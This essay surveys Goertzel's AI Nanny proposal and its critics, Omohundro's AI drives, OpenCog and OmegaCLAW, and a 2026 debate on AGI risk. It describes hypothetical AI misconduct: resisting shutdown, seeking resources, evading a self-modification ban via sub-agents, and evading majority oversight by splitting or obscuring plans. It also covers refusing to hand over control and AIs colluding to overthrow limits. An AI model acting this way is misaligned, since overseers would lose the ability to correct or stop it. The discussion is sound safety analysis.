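There would be little reason to settle for an AI Nanny if a Friendly AI were just as easy to build. Someone had told Goertzel that the Nanny would be harder, which he found "wholly implausible". He replied that keeping a machine's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself raises thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that many unforeseeable engineering problems would follow once those were solved. No one could be sure, either, how something massively more intelligent than its makers would behave. He considered the Nanny, by contrast, "merely" a very large and difficult project in science and engineering.

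Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that a safe Nanny would need solutions to most of the same problems as a Friendly AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy explained that the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming people, and that it was unclear how much easier such goals would be to define than those of an AI with more freedom. They concluded that the idea had promise but might not work. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Althaus's post, thought the Nanny looked even harder. He wrote that the usual arguments about Friendly AI applied to it with similar strength, and that its makers would also be asking it to grant a specific wish.

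Jimrandomh was more sympathetic. He thought that capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, but that giving the capped AI control of the world brought back most of the danger. Its goals could drift even if it never changed its own code, because the world and the definitions the AI used to understand it would both change. He also found loopholes in the rule about majority opposition. The Nanny could present an action attractively, split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or do things too complex for anyone to understand and oppose. He considered the duty to be open-minded a security hole, since a machine that accepts good corrections may accept bad ones too.

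Goertzel was right that the Nanny avoids the hard problem of keeping its goals through repeated radical redesign, but those goals would still have to be defined. To obey the majority rule, the Nanny would have to predict what people would think if they knew more, which is a small version of the extrapolation that he and Pitt found so doubtful in Yudkowsky's plan. Goertzel conceded that specifying the goals was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

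He also held the two projects to different standards, faulting Friendly AI because nobody could come close to guaranteeing it but asking only that the Nanny be better than the alternatives. A Nanny that met his standard might well be easier to build than a Friendly AI that met Yudkowsky's. But Muehlhauser and Salamon were talking about a safe Nanny, and if its makers need anything like Yudkowsky's level of assurance before putting it in charge of the world, it loses much of that advantage.

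The difficulty would also depend on the kind of AGI. Goertzel expected little trouble in turning a system with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, into a Nanny. He thought it might be much harder with a machine closely modelled on the brain, if its designers didn't understand well how it represented things. He suspected that systems like OpenCog would come first. The neural networks of 2026 are opaque enough to resemble the case he thought would be harder, though they aren't copies of the brain.

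Nesov also worried that the proposal was vague enough for many AGI projects to adopt it as cover without changing their work or their understanding of the risks. Goertzel and Pitt's two racing teams make that worry more concrete, because openly published work on the Nanny would help both teams if the same code could produce either a Nanny or an unrestrained AGI.

### Omohundro's drives

Another critic asked whether the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already proved that any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but said that its arguments were "mainly evolutionary". He thought they applied to an AI competing for survival with others about as strong as itself, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got one past its defences or it met aliens.

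This misreads *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which is surprising because Goertzel co-edited the conference proceedings that contained it. The paper starts from goal-seeking systems of any design. Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains that the robot will resist being switched off, because then it would play no more chess, and will seek more resources, because they help with almost any goal. It would do both even if it had no rival.

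Competition enters one part of the argument, which may be what Goertzel remembered. Omohundro claimed that advanced AIs will come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, who maximise their expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles for ever without ending up better off, and a rival could make money from those preferences. Markets and natural selection therefore tend to remove irrational behaviour. But Omohundro said they act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would examine itself for every possible weakness, which it could do even without competitors.

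The error does not invalidate the proposal, because Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it, and Goertzel meant to counteract several. One of the drives supports his argument. When critics asked why the Nanny wouldn't become a dictator, he replied that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. Omohundro likewise expected most AIs to protect their goals, since changing them would make an AI less likely to achieve its current ones. However, a Nanny would protect its goals even if they were badly written.

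Omohundro's reasoning is more damaging to the limit on self-improvement. He considered giving an AI a revulsion against changing itself and predicted that it would look for a way around the feeling. It might build a separate agent to do the forbidden thinking, or run improved software on top of its original code. Goertzel could answer that the Nanny would also have a duty to suppress dangerous agents, including its own, but its makers would have to define that duty broadly enough to cover every such trick. A Nanny that was good at curing disease and blocking dangerous inventions would also have reasons to stay in charge after 200 years, when it was due to hand over control. Its makers would have to set its priorities so that the duty to leave outweighed those reasons, and Goertzel did not say how they should do this.

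### Who would install it, and who could remove it

Critics told Goertzel that a Nanny would require a world government. "OK, yes it would … sort of," he answered. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He found both routes conceivable and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the dangers. That expectation is hard to reconcile with his and Pitt's argument against a ban on AGI, which relied on how slowly governments agree even about obvious threats such as nuclear weapons. His best reply would be that governments would have to agree on a Nanny only once, whereas they would have to keep a ban going for decades. Goertzel and Pitt asked how the Nanny could come to power ethically, but offered no answer.

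An AI Nanny's developers might hide an override that made it obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reasons not to, because anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor deterrent, since honest developers could be suspected too. His recommendation of an open, international and democratic project is stronger, because more people could check the code.

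Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake. Elsewhere he advised getting a feel for how the Nanny behaved before giving it too much power. That would catch some flaws, but testing a weak Nanny can't fully show what a powerful one would do.

He also said he had no idea what would happen after 200 years. He suggested that if the hard problems were still unsolved, people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Richard Kennaway, another commenter under Althaus's post, pointed to Britain's income tax as a precedent. Britain introduced the present tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still expires and is renewed every year.

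A reader of the IEET copy objected to the idea on political grounds, writing that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" help to justify existing oppression. Goertzel, who described himself as a rebel who hated bosses and bureaucracies, said that the Nanny irritated him too and agreed that it was "odious". But he thought government was also odious, and that without it armed gangs would impose something worse. He said he would not have written the article at 22, but at 44 he had come to terms with a universe that ignored his ideals. He presented the essay as a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and asked readers for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

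### The 2012 version

In January 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a version for academic readers, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012). It starts from a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thought that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is a "motivational defeater", meaning that people or human-level AIs give up trying to create far more intelligent machines. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. In h+ Magazine he had mostly asked what people should do, but here he was partly predicting what they might choose to do.

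He also widened the idea to include a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally". This conflicted with his fifth premise and with his reason for choosing the word "nanny", which was that a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. The following month he and Pitt again described a temporary Nanny, but without the 200-year limit. It would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough. Goertzel and Pitt did not say who would decide when that was.

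## The interviews on building AGI and on its risks

In April 2011, four months before Goertzel published his essay about the AI Nanny, he interviewed Steve Omohundro for h+ Magazine and asked what he thought of the idea. The interview is one of 26 dialogues that Goertzel later collected in a book.

Goertzel (2013) explained in *Between Ape and Artilect* that in late 2010 he decided to turn some of his ongoing conversations with researchers into articles. He emailed each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, and continued until he had enough to edit into a single dialogue. He did most of the interviews in late 2010 and early 2011 and the rest by 2012. For the book, he changed only the formatting and some of the introductions. He released the book under a licence that lets anyone copy it unaltered for non-commercial purposes, and 33rd Square's *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014)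 announced it in March of that year.

Goertzel estimates that between half and two-thirds of the book's chapters concern AGI. The others cover subjects such as ageing, nanotechnology, surveillance and religion. The interviewees include Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the pirate research library Sci-Hub, and the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach. Moral Machines' *Wallach in H+ Magazine* (2011) quotes Wallach, who had meditated for 43 years, admitting to "a touch of the mystic" in his ideas about consciousness. Cliff Joslyn's interview is not in the book.

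Goertzel wrote that most of the pieces were conversations between friends or colleagues, and that he included many of his own opinions, partly because he likes to talk too much. They are therefore a good record of his views but contain few hostile questions. The main exception whose date and origin I can identify is Luke Muehlhauser's.

That exchange began in January 2012 with *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), part of a LessWrong series in which Muehlhauser interviewed people about AGI.

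### How OpenCog is meant to work

Goertzel designed OpenCog on the assumption that no single AI method is enough. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* describes three that Goertzel combines. Neural networks find patterns in data, symbolic systems reason with explicit statements, and evolutionary learning generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them. Engineers can't simply join the three, so Goertzel has them all contribute to one knowledge graph, a map of objects, events and ideas, and of the relations between them.

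The methods could help one another. In an invented example, a robot is looking for a cup. Its neural network detects a handle behind a box and adds "possible cup" to the graph. The reasoning system raises the probability because the box is in a kitchen, where cups are common. Evolutionary learning then tests ways of reaching around the box and stores the one that works, so the reasoning system can use it next time. The reasoning system uses Probabilistic Logic Networks, a method Goertzel invented for drawing conclusions from things that are only probably true.

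Two of his interviewees were pursuing different designs. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought that AI research had gone wrong by working on one problem at a time. His 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers should build general-purpose systems that adapt to their surroundings and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. Emerj's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart May Lead the Way* reports that Wang is looking for a single principle behind all intelligence and thinks nobody can define the parts of a mind correctly without an idea of the whole. OpenCog has an overall plan but no single principle of the kind Wang wants.

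The book opens with Itamar Arel's dialogue, "AGI via Deep Learning". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. In 2009 Arel predicted human-level AI within ten years, and the blog post *The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI* (2009) called his optimism "almost surreal". He was wrong about the date, but the leading systems of 2026 use deep learning.

### Waiting for a Sputnik

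In another dialogue, "Seeking the Sputnik of AGI", Hugo de Garis interviewed Goertzel. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 alarmed the United States into spending heavily on space, and Goertzel wanted a demonstration of AGI striking enough to do the same for his field.

In his early forecasts, Goertzel assumed that the funding would come. Around 2007 he was giving talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) describes one approach he favoured, raising young AIs in virtual worlds so that developers would not constantly have to deal with real sensors and motors. When Dambrot interviewed him in 2011, OpenCog was controlling game characters in such worlds.

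In May 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of human extinction from AI (Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates the episode to 19 May). In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade early. Goertzel replied that the human species hadn't really tried, and that the people who controlled the money took AGI seriously only after they saw that ChatGPT could write a college admissions essay.

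The Sputnik moment did come, but from another team, and most of the money went to large neural networks. Goertzel was right that far more funding would speed up AI, though most of the specialists at AGI-09 had disagreed. OpenCog's record gives little reason to think it would have reached the human level with the same money. According to The New York Times, Goertzel later built a robot called Desdemona, essentially to mimic the language of his books. The newspaper also described many people in his field as poor at telling what is real from what they want to be real.

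He told Shapira that his team had spent three years on Hyperon, a framework that can run at larger scale, and was now moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He was most excited about OmegaCLAW, an agent that combines an ordinary language model with symbolic memory like OpenCog's and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. He said it was the first system in his AGI career to show far more ability than he thought he was putting in. Much of OmegaCLAW's ability, however, comes from its language model.

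Goertzel thinks language models could be a valuable part of an AGI but not its centre. Developers train a model and then freeze it, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. If they kept training the model on new material, it would tend to lose what it already knew. He also called language models derivative because they can only recombine their training data "in a shallow way". That criticism was already looking weak. Three days after the debate came out, Shapira discussed an OpenAI model that had just disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, in the livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Mathematicians had worked for nearly 80 years on the underlying problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

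### Teaching a machine human values

Omohundro told Goertzel that he disliked the phrase "existential risk" because it assumes that people know which existence is at risk. He thought it would be harder to tell when something precious had been lost once people could alter their genomes and bodies. He wanted to protect qualities such as love, humour and curiosity, but he worried that attempts to measure them would destroy them, as standardised testing had discouraged creativity in schools.

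In *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI*, Goertzel (2011) suggested that a value such as "family" might have no meaning apart from human culture as a whole, so a machine that satisfied an abstract definition of it could still miss what mattered. He proposed teaching AGIs by example and bringing them up within human culture, so that nobody would need to define the values first. Omohundro liked the idea, saying that every generation has to learn its culture afresh, so whatever survives must be easy to learn. But he worried that AGIs might soon develop too fast for human society to keep up.

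This proposal avoids the formal definition of friendliness that Goertzel and Pitt thought unattainable. But human culture has adapted to human learners, who are born with a capacity for sympathy and a wish to belong. A machine without these traits might learn exactly what people value without coming to share those values.

Goertzel said that a bad culture could corrupt an AGI however good its rules were, much as life in the Soviet Union had looked little like the laws on paper. People might therefore want to improve their culture before building AGI, but he doubted that they could wait, because they would probably need AGI to protect them from other technologies.

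Omohundro agreed that the world would need "a kind of global immune system", and he expected progress in formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, to make one provably safe. He was more hopeful about such proofs than Goertzel was. He preferred many AIs that kept one another in check to a single powerful one, because mistakes in its design might quickly become irreversible. One safeguard would be to limit the matter and energy each AI could use, though he pointed out that small AIs might band together to overthrow the arrangement.

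### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel disagreed more sharply with the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, from October 2010, he used "Scary Idea" to mean the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might threaten human existence but disputed the "very probably". He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for that stronger claim, so he had to construct one himself.

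Muehlhauser's dialogue with Goertzel is the fullest exchange on the point. The two agreed that AGI was likely this century, that it would completely transform the world, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. They disagreed about goals. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, so a machine that turned every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse could be highly intelligent. But he found the goal stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals.

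By April 2012 Muehlhauser and Goertzel were discussing Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so that almost any pairing of the two is possible in principle. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel replied that this might be true but hardly mattered, because the important question is which combinations are likely in practice. He instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", under which a mind's intelligence and its goals depend heavily on each other in the real world. He expected that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would end up with a less idiotic goal.

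A reader on LessWrong observed that pi was an unlucky choice, since plenty of intelligent people happily spend their lives on it. Muehlhauser raised a more basic objection, asking why a machine would change its goal at all, given the drive to protect goals that Omohundro had described. Goertzel answered that thinking of a superhuman mind as an optimiser was like a dog thinking of a person as an "eating and mating power". That is a reasonable warning against confident predictions, but it doesn't explain what would change the machine's goal, and it counts equally against his own prediction that the goal would improve.

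Goertzel had a stronger argument against Bostrom's claim that seeking resources and protecting one's goals would help with a "wide range" of final goals. That range need not include the goals of the AGIs that people actually build. Muehlhauser thought it would, because any system intelligent enough to make plans would look for ways around rules that hindered them. Another reader, commenting on Muehlhauser and Goertzel, thought they disagreed because people at LessWrong tended to imagine AGI as a computer program, while people who thought like Goertzel imagined something closer to a person.

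Goertzel ended the dialogue by saying that reason was much weaker than intuition on both sides. In his view, the Singularity Institute could show only that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could show only that OpenCog might plausibly reach the human level and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He added that a rough intuition is enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This accurately describes democratic societies, but it is much less convincing as a guide to what ought to happen, because if both claims are merely plausible, the people who start the project are risking everyone else's lives on an intuition.

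"Nine Ways", which Goertzel and Pitt published between the two halves of the dialogue, sets out what Goertzel would do in place of a proof. It recommends that developers teach an AGI ethics in stages through interaction with people, give it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. It also recommends creating a community of AGIs that support one another. The ninth recommendation is to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Starting early and then going slowly is a coherent plan only if no rival is close enough behind to overtake the developers.

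### Upbringing and acceleration in 2026

Three years after the dialogue, in an essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) compared Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas with those of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute. He now relies on Weinbaum's account of intelligence, in which any living system tries both to preserve itself and to grow into something new. The Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025) also includes his discussion of whether alignment is achievable. Goertzel's debate with Shapira a year later covers his views on that question and on timing at length.

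Goertzel expected human-level AGI in about 2029, though he thought it might come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. He thought it would become significantly superhuman six to 12 months later, a firmer prediction than he and Loosemore had made in 2011. He reasoned that the AGI could rewrite its own software to use its existing hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently, and that better chips would bring a similar gain within another year or two. He allowed for months rather than a week only because an AGI might be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about taking a soldering iron to their own brain.

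When asked for the probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent" and said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it. But he said the danger without AGI was considerable, given nuclear weapons, future bioweapons and the people in charge of them. Shapira then asked him to imagine a dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he believed his own group would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and doubling everyone's speed would keep it ahead. This argument depends on his group being ahead, and by his own account the dial would also speed up the developers he trusts least.

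Goertzel's case for open, decentralised development doesn't depend on his winning the race to build AGI. He thinks the most dangerous time will be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use the machines for their own ends. He would rather many groups around the world had such machines than that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlled one. After that period, he expects networks of superintelligences to cooperate, since they could share thoughts directly and would solve more problems together than by fighting. Shapira couldn't see how a balance would hold among so many players with superhuman power. Goertzel's answer deals mainly with the later period, so it does little to show that the earlier, more dangerous one would be stable.

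Goertzel still held the view on alignment that he had put to Omohundro. He said that raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", and he thought he had managed it with his three adult children. Shapira objected that it was hard to tell how much of their compassion was innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was innate, and said an AGI would need a suitable design and compassionate goals from the start as well as a good upbringing. He considered this no harder than other major feats of engineering, but thought funding it would be harder because companies want profit and governments want military advantage.

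Goertzel said his mathematical work had convinced him that a superintelligence with compassionate goals would probably keep them as it modified itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had no comparable proof for a machine at roughly the human level, which is where he sees the greatest danger. He also hadn't convinced himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind. He still called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", but conceded that its weakest version was probably true.

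OmegaCLAW was already giving him practical experience of the problem. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted or disabled itself by rewriting its own code, so his team had it test changes on a copy first. Shapira asked when he would give up some capability for more alignment. "We haven't hit that point yet", he replied. The system did not yet have its goals for compassionate behaviour, which he planned to start testing in the autumn. He said he would have preferred to solve the problem by theory alone, but that AI develops through a mixture of theory and practice.

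In the livestream afterwards, Shapira agreed that a superintelligence's goals would probably be stable, but he worried that they might settle on something terrible before then. He argued that people can learn from mistakes only while they can stop the machine and fix it, and that today's coding agents make this look easier than it will be because they still obey a stop command.
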